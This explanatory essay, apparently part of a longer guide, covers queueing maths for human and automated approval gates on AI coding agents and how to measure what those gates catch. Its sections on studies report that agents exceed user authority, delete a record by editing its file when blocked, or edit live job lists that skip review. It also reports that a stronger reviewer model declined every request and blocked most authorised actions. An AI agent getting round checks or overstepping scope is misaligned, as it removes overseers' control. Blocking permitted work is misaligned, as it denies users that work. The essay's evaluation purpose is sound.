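The 11% is a share of stops, so approvals could take up more or less than 11% of the waiting time. The stops counted are ones Claude chose to make, rather than prompts that the surrounding software raises because a command matches a policy, so the 11% doesn't measure how often approval gates stop an agent.

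Some stops fit two categories. For example, an agent might report that it has finished a repair and ask whether to install it. A workable test is whether the agent would have continued under the comparator. If it would have installed the repair without asking, the wait counts as delay caused by the gate.

Time outside the model also includes more than waiting for people. In Blahunka's log, Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours, and the model was working for only 26% of that time. Another agent approved the plans. The other 74% went to tool calls, such as tests and builds, and idle time between turns. Counting everything outside the model as human delay would have put that delay at nearly 11 hours.

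### How long agents run between human inputs

A three-minute wait adds little to an hour of work, but if the agent stops every 45 seconds, waits of that length take up most of the session. The median Claude Code turn lasted roughly 45 seconds in Anthropic's data from late 2025 to early 2026. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then declined somewhat while the number of users doubled.

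Turn length is an imperfect measure of how much freedom people give an agent, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and harder tasks take longer. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. New users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Now that most interactive sessions start with an automated reviewer, agents probably run longer between human inputs.

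Anthropic's internal figures show the same trend. In December 2025, the company reported that Claude Code generally handled about 20 actions before needing human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures combine approvals with other kinds of input.

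To compare such figures, readers need to know what counts as an input. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a series of interactions with human input at either end. In the worked example, agents do 4,000 minutes of work on 200 tasks. The average run is 20 minutes if only a new task counts as input, but 8 minutes if each of the 300 approvals also counts, because the same work is then divided into 500 runs.

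### Anthropic's 80% figure

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's staff, found that agents in interactive sessions spent 80% of elapsed time waiting for people. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes interactive sessions as those that individual employees direct.

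The share of time lost to people is easy to misquote, because the summary line of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives it as 80% of session delays, while the article itself gives 80% of elapsed time. If an agent worked for 90 minutes and lost another ten, eight of them to a person, people would account for 80% of the delay but only 8% of the elapsed time.

The figure doesn't measure approval gates either. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a summary on a Chinese financial news site, describes the agents as waiting for instructions, confirmation of results or the next direction. An agent that has finished its work while its user is in a meeting would fit that description, and so would one waiting for approval.

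Elapsed time normally means clock time, and it is unclear from these descriptions whether the researchers excluded nights or abandoned sessions. Including them could raise the idle share considerably. An agent that works for two hours of an eight-hour day is idle for 75% of it, but if the user leaves the session open until the next morning, the idle share rises to 92%. Short waits could also produce an idle share of 80%, even without nights. This would happen if every run lasted 45 seconds, the Claude Code median, and the average wait was three minutes.

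How idle time is counted also affects the study's finding that interactive agents logged six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Suppose agents were idle for 80% of the time their sessions were open that month. If the six hours include idle time, the agents were active for 1.2 of them. If the six hours are all active time, sessions were open for 30 hours per employee hour. Over a 40-hour week, that is 1,200 hours per employee, equivalent to about seven sessions open day and night.

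Hochstein's more basic criticism is that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A high idle share can simply mean that people have opened more sessions than they can attend to. Suppose each turn takes two minutes of a person's attention and then eight minutes of the agent's work. One person can keep five agents busy, each waiting 20% of the time. With 20 agents, each waits 80% of the time, but the person still starts one turn every two minutes, so the output is the same. The extra idle time does almost no harm unless the company pays for agents by the hour or someone urgently needs a particular result.

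The person's time is still scarce. They are busy all the time in both versions of the example, which fits the study's conclusion about attention. The company would get more done if each turn needed less attention, but closing 15 of the sessions to improve the percentage wouldn't help.

### The reviewer's own cost

The log gives reviewer time directly, but it doesn't show what the interruptions do to the reviewer's other work.

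*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports a study of 12 people who use agents every day. They felt that staying to watch an agent wasted their time, but that switching away fragmented their attention and made them lose context they needed when they returned. In a second study, 16 people tried an assistant that reads the agent's run and points out decisions the agent has made, which helped them stay focused on their main task. These findings suggest that waiting for agents takes up time and attention, but the groups were small and their impressions can't be converted into minutes per approval.

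The number of interruptions depends on how requests reach the reviewer. In the worked example, the reviewer handles about five requests at a time, so the 300 requests cause about 60 interruptions. If each interruption takes away two minutes of concentration, the reviewer loses 120 minutes. An immediate alert for every request could remove the six minutes that each one waits unseen, saving up to 1,800 minutes of agent time. But it could also cause 300 interruptions, and the reviewer would then lose 600 minutes instead of 120. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on the relative value of an hour of agent time and an hour of reviewer time.

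A company can replace the assumed two minutes with its own measurement by alternating half-days with and without the gate and comparing how much other work reviewers finish in each. For example, a reviewer who answers customer emails might answer 40 in a half-day without the gate and 25 in a half-day with it. The gate then reduces that reviewer's output by 15 emails per half-day, which includes the effects of time spent on requests and time lost to interruptions.

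## Turning waiting time into lost throughput

The 300 requests in the worked example's log kept agents waiting for 50 hours in total. The company may have lost a lot of output in those hours or none, depending on whether more tasks were ready for the agents to start.

Suppose all 200 tasks are ready at the start and each agent begins a new one as soon as it finishes the last. Without a gate, the ten agents finish 30 tasks an hour and the batch takes 400 minutes. With a gate, each task also includes the waiting time for its requests:

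tasks per hour = 60 × agents ÷ (work minutes per task + requests per task × response time)

With the 10-minute response time in the log, a task takes 35 minutes, so throughput falls to 17.1 tasks an hour and the batch takes 700 minutes.

Now suppose the company improves the gate so that each request triggers its own alert, which the reviewer sees after four minutes on average, and the agent resumes as soon as the reviewer decides. Queueing and reading take about two minutes instead of three, because requests no longer arrive five at a time. The response time is now six minutes, which the example uses from here on. A task takes 29 minutes, throughput is 20.7 tasks an hour (31% less than without a gate), and the batch takes 580 minutes. Wrong refusals would lower throughput further.

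### Little's law

The 31% can also be worked out from Little's law, the basic accounting rule of queueing theory:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per minute, and W is the average number of minutes each one stays. In the gated batch, 300 requests arrive in 580 minutes, or 0.517 a minute, and each stays open for six minutes. Multiplying 0.517 by six gives 3.1 open requests, so an average of 3.1 of the ten agents are waiting at any time.

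*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the rule works because an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time, so the same minutes count towards both the average queue length and the average wait. In the example, 300 waits of six minutes make 1,800 agent-minutes, and dividing by the 580 minutes elapsed again gives an average of 3.1 agents waiting. The ten agents have 5,800 minutes between them and spend 4,000 working and 1,800 waiting.

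Little proves that the law holds exactly over any period that starts and ends with an empty system, as a batch does. It holds regardless of the order in which the reviewer answers requests or whether they arrive in rushes. A company can therefore use the law to check its log. If a dashboard shows an average of four agents waiting for approval but the average calculated from the log is 3.1, either the dashboard or the log is wrong.

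The company would need a model of the queue to predict how long requests would wait if it added agents. The law can't predict this because W is one of its inputs.

### The queue in front of one reviewer

Reviewer utilisation, written ρ (rho), is the share of a reviewer's time that requests take up. The reviewer in the example is busy 52% of the time, but requests still queue because some arrive while the reviewer is reading another. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a classical formula for the average wait at a single reviewer:

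Q = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Average time in the queue before reading starts | 1.07 minutes |
| s | Average reviewer time per request | 1 minute |
| λ | Requests arriving per minute | 0.517 |
| ρ | Utilisation, which is λ × s | 0.517 |
| v | Variance of reviewer time divided by its squared average | 1 |

If every review takes equally long, v is 0. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption in which most reviews are short and a few are long, v is 1. Adding the minute of reading to Q gives the two minutes used above.

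The term ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) makes the queue grow much faster than the workload. With one-minute reviews, the average time in the queue is 3 minutes at 75% utilisation, 9 minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. At 95%, a few more requests would lengthen the queue considerably, even though the reviewer is idle for three minutes an hour and may seem to a manager to have room for them.

Requests also wait longer when review times vary more. Suppose 95% of reviews take 30 seconds and 5% take 10.5 minutes. The average is still one minute, but v rises to 4.75, and at the same utilisation requests queue for 3.1 minutes instead of 1.07.

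Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance can therefore reduce the human time per task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a manual task takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI help, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the person misses and that later requires rework. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but v rises from 0.10 to 1.25. When 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI help. Above about 0.76 tasks per hour, AI help shortens the wait, because the manual team is so close to full capacity that the time saved matters more than the added variation.

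These numbers are hypothetical, but they give some reason for caution about tools that summarise requests for reviewers. A summary might shorten most reviews, but an error in it could later cause a long investigation that the reviewer would have to fit in among other requests.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. If a company starts ten agents on similar tasks at once, many of their first requests will arrive together. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for such cases, which replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how irregular the gaps between requests are. A value of 3 would double the queueing time in the worked example.

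### Getting back to 30 tasks an hour

The company needs 16 agents to restore the original 30 tasks an hour. Thirty tasks produce 45 requests, which raises the reviewer's utilisation to 75%. Queueing and reading then take four minutes instead of two, so the response time rises to eight minutes and a task takes 32. A calculation based on 29 minutes per task gives only 14.5 agents because it leaves out this added delay.

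The six extra agents may not cost much, because the batch still contains 4,000 minutes of agent work and 300 minutes of review, and an agent uses little computing while it waits. Most of the added cost is for setting up and managing more workspaces.

With one reviewer, adding agents stops increasing throughput at 40 tasks an hour, because the reviewer can decide at most 60 requests an hour and each task requires 1.5 on average.

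The waiting formula is only approximate for a small, fixed number of agents because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue gets. When four of ten agents are waiting, only six can raise new requests. The results below come from a standard calculation for a fixed number of agents, again assuming exponential review times.

| Agents | Response time | Tasks per hour | Reviewer utilisation |
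|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 minutes | 20.9 | 52% |
| 15 | 6.8 minutes | 29.8 | 75% |
| 16 | 7.1 minutes | 31.4 | 78% |
| 20 | 8.7 minutes | 36.3 | 91% |
| 25 | 12.1 minutes | 39.3 | 98% |
| 40 | 26.7 minutes | 40.0 | 100% |

With ten agents, the simple formula is close enough. It also correctly gives 16 as the number of agents needed to complete 30 tasks an hour, since 15 fall just short. Near saturation, it greatly overestimates the delay. With 25 agents, it puts queueing and reading at 54 minutes, when the true figure for a fixed group is about eight.

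A company that doesn't trust either calculation can use limits on throughput that don't depend on the arrival pattern or the distribution of review times. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives them from two extreme cases. If a request never has to wait behind another, a task in the example takes 27.5 minutes and ten agents finish 21.8 tasks an hour. If every request waits behind one from each of the other nine agents, a task takes 41 minutes and the ten agents finish 14.6 tasks an hour. A measured throughput outside this range would mean one of the inputs is wrong.

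The chapter also describes an insurance company that was considering new computers and expected one model to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its existing machines. That model had a much faster disk but a slightly slower processor, and the processor was the bottleneck. Tests confirmed that the new model would perform worse with about fifteen or more terminals in use.

An approval gate limits faster agents in a similar way. Suppose a new model halves the work per task to 10 minutes. Without a gate, ten agents would finish 60 tasks an hour instead of 30. With the same gate as before, they would finish about 30 instead of 20.9, so the loss would rise from 30% to about 50%. A company should therefore recalculate the gate's price whenever it changes its agents' model.

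### Spare agents, limited agents and a saturated reviewer

The batch in the worked example has limited agents. There is always another task ready, so every minute of waiting reduces output.

When there are spare agents, the gate delays tasks but doesn't reduce output. Suppose the company's staff submit only 12 tasks an hour. The ten agents still finish all of them, but each task takes about eight minutes longer. By Little's law, the average number of agents in use rises from 4 to 5.6, still well below ten. Whether the same gate, with the same response time, reduces output can therefore change from season to season with demand.

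A reviewer is saturated when requests arrive faster than one person can decide them. This can happen when agents start new tasks instead of waiting. Twenty agents that never stop could complete the work for 60 tasks an hour and raise 90 requests. The reviewer would decide 60 requests an hour, so the backlog would grow by 30 an hour. After an eight-hour day it would contain 240 requests, or four hours of reading. Agents that stop and wait can have only one open request each, so the surplus stays in the list of unstarted tasks.

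*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates such a backlog in teams of people and agents. In each sprint, a fixed period of development work, agents pass a random number of problems to people. The average number is proportional to the work the agents finish and rises as the team puts off repairs to its code. Unresolved problems carry over to the next sprint. Because the simulation counts in whole sprints, it can show the backlog growing from one sprint to the next but not how many minutes each agent waits.

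A reviewer with time to spare today may still become saturated as the load grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. At 30% annual growth, doubling a fixed capacity delays saturation by only 2.6 years. At that rate, the reviewer in the worked example would go from 52% to 100% utilisation in two and a half years.

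Naito's argument concerns patent applications, court filings and academic papers, which anyone can submit. A company chooses how many agents it runs, so it can limit the review load in a way that a patent office can't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and tracking how long requests have been in the queue. If the load gets too high, the company can pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

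### Adding reviewers

When several reviewers share one queue, a request has to wait only if all of them are busy. The average time in the queue is

Q = P × s ÷ (m × (1 − ρ))

Here m is the number of reviewers and s is still the average reviewer time per request. Utilisation, ρ, is now λ × s ÷ m. P is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy, which comes from the Erlang C formula:

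P = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)! + B), where B = aᵐ ÷ (m! × (1 − ρ))

Here a is λ × s, the average number of busy reviewers, and m! is 1 × 2 × … × m. The formula assumes independent arrivals and exponential review times. For two reviewers, the sum before the last B is 1 + a.

At 30 tasks an hour, a is 0.75. With two reviewers, ρ is 0.375, B is 0.45 and P is about 0.20, so requests queue for ten seconds on average. The company could then finish 30 tasks an hour with 14 agents instead of 16. But with the original ten agents, a second reviewer would raise throughput only from 20.7 to 21.7 tasks an hour, because requests would still go unseen for four minutes. Keeping one reviewer and cutting the unseen time to two minutes would raise throughput to 22.7 tasks an hour.

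Sharing reviewers between teams can help more than hiring. If two teams each have a reviewer at 75% utilisation, requests wait three minutes in the queue. A shared queue cuts this to 1.3 minutes, as long as each reviewer can judge the other team's requests. The wait still rises steeply near full utilisation, to more than nine minutes at 95%. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), which models doctors confirming diagnoses made by AI, finds the same steep rise with 6, 10 and 15 doctors.

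Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses the formula for several reviewers to model requests from AI agents. The paper's arrival rate is per agent, so a company with ten agents has to multiply it by ten before using the formula. Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the number of requests can help more than adding staff. In the worked example, halving requests helps more even without saturation. It would raise throughput to about 24.9 tasks an hour, compared with 21.7 from adding a second reviewer, because each request avoided also saves its four unseen minutes. However, the company would miss any errors that reviewers would have caught in those requests.

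### Deadlines and changing thresholds

The average wait can look acceptable even when many requests miss a deadline. In Besanson's design, the system automatically refuses an action if no one decides in time. In one example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait for a person's decision, and the system refuses any still undecided after ten minutes.

Suppose the worked example had the same ten-minute limit and each request went unseen for exactly four minutes. The reviewer would have six minutes to reach it and decide. With ten agents, about 5% of requests would miss the limit, although the average response time is six minutes. At 30 tasks an hour, about 22% would miss it. Both figures are slightly too high, because expired requests shorten the queue for the others. Nearly all the expired requests would be harmless, so the deadline would cause the loss of work that would otherwise only be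 delayed.

If a reviewer doesn't answer a request before its deadline, refusing it automatically is safer than approving it automatically, which would let the agent act without review whenever the reviewer was busy. But some tasks fail because a request expired, so a company that sets deadlines has to count those failures as well as waiting time when it calculates lost throughput.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) consider a system that sends each arriving task to a team of experts if its risk score is above a threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the policy that minimizes cost raises the threshold as the queue grows, so more tasks go through without review. The threshold falls when the automated system becomes less reliable. Past a certain load, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

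The model assumes that the risk score is available immediately and that the company can put a price on every error and delay, which few companies could do confidently. A company that adopted such a threshold would send more actions to review on quiet days than on busy ones, and its reviewers might catch fewer errors when rushed. A price measured on a quiet day would then misstate both the cost and the benefit of review on a busy one.

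### From machines and robots to agents

This kind of accounting is older than AI agents. A 1957 study modelled a single repairman looking after machines in the British cotton industry. A machine stops when it needs fixing, and it has to wait if he is already working on another.

Robotics researchers later asked how many robots one operator can supervise, a number they call fan-out. A simple estimate divides the length of a robot's whole cycle by the part that needs the operator. In the worked example, an agent works for 13.3 minutes per request and then needs one minute of review, so one reviewer could handle about 14 agents if requests appeared on the screen immediately. If each request first goes unseen for four minutes, the number rises to about 18. The delay means that more agents are needed to keep the reviewer busy, but the reviewer is no more productive.

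The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no two agents need the reviewer at once. When requests arrive at random, some overlap, and 18 agents finish about 34 tasks an hour, although the reviewer could handle 40.

More recent robotics research deals with which robot the operator should help next. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* reviews several approaches. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which the operator can rank robots by a score calculated separately for each one. Costen and colleagues (2024) designed a system in which robots bid for help.

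*When Should AI Agents Ask?* applies the problem to AI agents that lack a piece of information. In each period of its model, the person is available with a fixed probability and can answer one question. An agent can ask, search old records for the answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The paper proves that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is always best, because answering one question delays the others. Its method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

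Some of that saving may not carry over to approval gates, because an agent can't find a person's consent in old records the way it can find a missing specification and withdraw its question. The paper's finding that agents with other work can benefit from asking earlier seems to apply, though. If an agent already knows the exact payment it must make in ten minutes, it can request approval now and keep working. In the worked example, an agent that made its request six minutes early would lose almost no time on average.

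## Counting the errors a gate stops, misses and causes

In the worked example, waiting for approval lowers throughput by 31%. The benefit to the company depends on how well its reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The counts below, invented like the rest of the example, cover the four possible outcomes of a decision.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
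| Harmful request | 4 catches | 2 misses | 6 |
| Harmless request | 5 wrong refusals | 289 correct approvals | 294 |
| Total | 9 | 291 | 300 |

The catch rate is four out of six, or 67%, and the rate of wrong refusals is five out of 294, or 1.7%. The example assumes that the tasks needed all 294 harmless actions. In practice, a reviewer will sometimes refuse a harmless but unnecessary step, such as repeating a test that has already passed. Such a refusal has almost no effect on the work, so the company should count it separately.

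### Why refusals alone say little

A company that doesn't label its requests sees only the bottom row, which shows nine refusals and an approval rate of 97%. That row would be the same whether the reviewer caught all six harmful requests and wrongly refused three harmless ones, or missed all six and wrongly refused nine harmless ones. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, because 98% of the requests are harmless.

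The same caution applies to the 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but careful users could also approve 97% of actions if most were harmless. Users reject plans more often, 39% of the time, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a user can reject a harmless plan simply to get a different design.

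The catch rate is also misleading on its own, since a gate that refused everything would catch every error. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that replaced the model behind Claude Code's automated reviewer with a stronger one. The reviewer then missed one of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority, down from ten, but wrongly refused 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. The stronger model had declined to answer every request that reached the reviewer's second, more careful stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its reviewer gives no verdict.

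*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives both error rates for its volunteers. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 66 of 120 harmful requests and refused 10 of 120 harmless ones. Of their 64 refusals, 54 (84%) were correct. This share depends heavily on the proportion of requests that are harmful, which was half in the study. With the same error rates, the reviewer in the worked example would catch about three harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 25 harmless ones, so only one refusal in ten would be correct.

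### Labelling the requests

Someone has to decide which requests were harmful without being influenced by the gate's decisions. A labeller who knows that a colleague refused a request may look harder for something wrong with it. To prevent this, the company can hide the decisions and shuffle the refused and approved requests together before labelling. Yang and colleagues used a stricter method. Each maintenance task had a fixed list of things the agent was allowed to change, and an action that touched anything else counted as out of scope. Few companies have such lists for everyday work, so people will have to judge, and they will disagree about some requests.

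Labellers need more evidence than the reviewer had. Wu and colleagues describe a task where the user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`, which also overwrote a source file. Claude Code's automated reviewer allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. A labeller who read only the command would have counted this as a correct approval. Running each action in the sandbox and recording which files change avoids that mistake.

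The label should also record whether the reviewer could have seen the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Some reports fit both descriptions. Clearer prompts might have prevented some of the 31 but would not help a user who has switched prompts off.

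Known incidents are a convenient but biased source of labelled actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the automated reviewer, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that everyone overlooked. The set would also be useless for measuring how well employees review, because some of the actions are in it because employees refused them.

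If a batch is too large to label in full, the company can label every refusal and a random sample of the approvals. This gives a good count of wrong refusals but a poor estimate of misses. If the company in the example labelled a third of its 291 approvals, the sample would have a 44% chance of containing neither of the two misses, in which case the company would report a catch rate of 100%.

### How much harm each catch prevents

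Catching an error matters more if it would have done serious, lasting damage. For its study of real sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates overreach by the agent from harm the user asked for.

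The table applies the severity scale to the six harmful requests in the worked example. The last column shows what would have happened if each action had gone ahead.

| Harmful request | Severity | Decision | Result if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared test folder | 3 | Refused | Staff restore it from a backup in an hour |
| Push unfinished code to the main branch | 4 | Refused | The server rejects it |
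| Pay an invoice twice | 5 | Refused | The company loses the money |
| Delete a production table | 7 | Refused | The company loses a day of orders |
| Overwrite a settings file | 2 | Approved | Staff restore it in five minutes |
| Send a customer list to the wrong supplier | 7 | Approved | Nobody can recall the message |

The reviewer stopped four harmful actions but prevented only three harms, because the server would have rejected the unfinished code anyway. Deleting the test folder would have caused an hour of repair work, so stopping it saved that hour rather than the value of the folder. The 67% catch rate also looks worse once severity is considered, because the reviewer missed one of the two most serious requests.

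Reporting catches at each severity level is better than adding up the grades. A 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 3, so a total would have no clear meaning.

The ungated arm of the experiment can help fill in the last column, provided the sandbox has the same server rules and backups as the live system. The company should also check how the gated task ended before it counts a harm as prevented. An agent that can't delete a record with one command may delete it by editing the file that stores it.

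### Planting errors safely

Six harmful requests are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and many batches will contain none. Planting errors adds more harmful requests, with labels known in advance.

In Anthropic's 2026 study, the software replaced the displayed text of one real prompt with a dangerous command that the agent had never proposed. Only the display changed, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous. A company can do the same at its own gate. After the reviewer decides on the planted request, the software should show the real one so that the agent gets an answer. The log should mark both requests, because the test delayed the real one. Reviewers should know that tests will occur, but not when or in what form. Whoever handles security alerts needs the full schedule, or a planted request could set off an investigation.

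The best planted errors resemble the harmful requests that agents really make, and past logs are a good source of these. Yang and colleagues recorded real proposals from three coding agents and resubmitted them to automated reviewers without executing them. A company could test human reviewers in the same way with its own recorded requests. If a request is invented, the files and folders it refers to need to exist. Otherwise, a careful reviewer who checks may find that the folder to be deleted isn't there and approve the request as harmless, and the approval will count as a miss.

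Planted errors can overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. A command to wipe a disk in the middle of a spelling correction is easy to spot, and a reviewer who catches it may still miss a payment to a supplier with a similar name. Frequent tests also keep people alert. Adding 30 planted errors to the 300 requests in the example would raise the harmful share from 2% to 11%, and a reviewer who finds an error in every ninth request will probably read more carefully than one who finds an error in every fiftieth. Spreading the 30 over ten such batches would raise the share only to 3%. A reviewer who suspects a test may also refuse anything unusual, so the company should check whether wrong refusals rise.

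Planted errors also cannot reveal harmful actions that never reach the gate. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any command. A test of the prompts they still saw would miss any harmful commands those rules let through.

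### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published its study in August 2026 when it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what was being evaluated. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

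Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The other two counts follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed about the same.

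The decline fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after answering many of them. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The overall gap is far too large to be due to chance, and because each person judged only one planted command, a few careless testers can't have produced it. It is less certain how far the result applies to other people. The testers didn't know the code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so developers working on their own projects would probably catch more. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier.

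People did much better in other studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers who saw conventional prompts stopped 45% of harmful requests, which made up half of the total. Yan's participants stopped 59.6% when every action needed their approval, and 39% of those requests were harmful. Anthropic's testers each saw one harmful request among what could be dozens of routine prompts, which is closer to real work. How rare the harmful requests were probably explains some of the gap, though the studies also used different people, tasks and prompts.

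Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and its results supported a change it wanted to make. The vendor's involvement helps, but Anthropic reports no rate of wrong refusals for either side of this comparison. The earlier article gives a rate of 0.4% for the automated reviewer, measured on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. That figure suggests the reviewer wasn't simply blocking most actions, but it comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions. Willison (2026), a software developer, has asked for more independent confirmation of the August announcement's separate result on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

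### Harm in real sessions

The August announcement also compares real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was lower with the automated reviewer at every level of severity.

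These sessions show what happens in real work, which the tester study can't, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so people may have used manual approval where a mistake could do the most damage. Some harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run under a user's standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, the manual and automated modes could each have 1,000 sessions, five of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

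### AmPermBench and the opposite result

Four months earlier, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's automated reviewer in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed most harmful actions. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling computing jobs. Many don't specify the exact target. For example, the user might ask the agent to cancel old jobs for a range of tickets when some of the matching jobs belong to colleagues. Hidden rules for each request define which targets the agent may touch.

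The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a model labelled each one using the hidden rules. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. The results fall into the same four outcomes as in the worked example.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Harmless action | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The catch rate was 19.0%, and the rate of wrong refusals was 19.8%. Agents safely completed 32.8% of tasks with the automated reviewer and 29.7% without it.

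Many actions never reached the reviewer, which partly explains the misses. Claude Code allowed edits to files inside the project without review, on the grounds that version control makes such edits easy to inspect and undo. In AmPermBench, some of these files were live lists of jobs and stored data, and agents that couldn't find the usual command edited the lists directly. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

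The larger difference is in what made the actions harmful. The commands in Anthropic's test were dangerous in themselves, whereas a harmful command in AmPermBench can differ from a harmless one only in that the job it cancels belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's earlier 17% miss rate to the workload, and don't treat it as a contradiction.

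Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its rate of wrong refusals from 42% to 2%.

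| Test of Claude Code's automated reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| AmPermBench, April, all actions | 19% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| AmPermBench, April, reviewed actions only | 30% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| AmPermBench, November, original requests | 46% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
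| AmPermBench, November, rules stated | 92% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

The November figures come from few actions, and the reviewer isn't consistent. When Yang and colleagues gave it the same 24 harmful actions three times with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The improvement from stating the rules is much larger than that variation. However, the added rules came from the benchmark's own answers and were complete, which a user's instructions rarely are.

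A company therefore needs to plant both obvious and ambiguous dangers, in roughly the proportions found in its own incidents. A reviewer that stops 89% of the obvious ones and 30% of the ambiguous ones would stop about 60% of an even mix.

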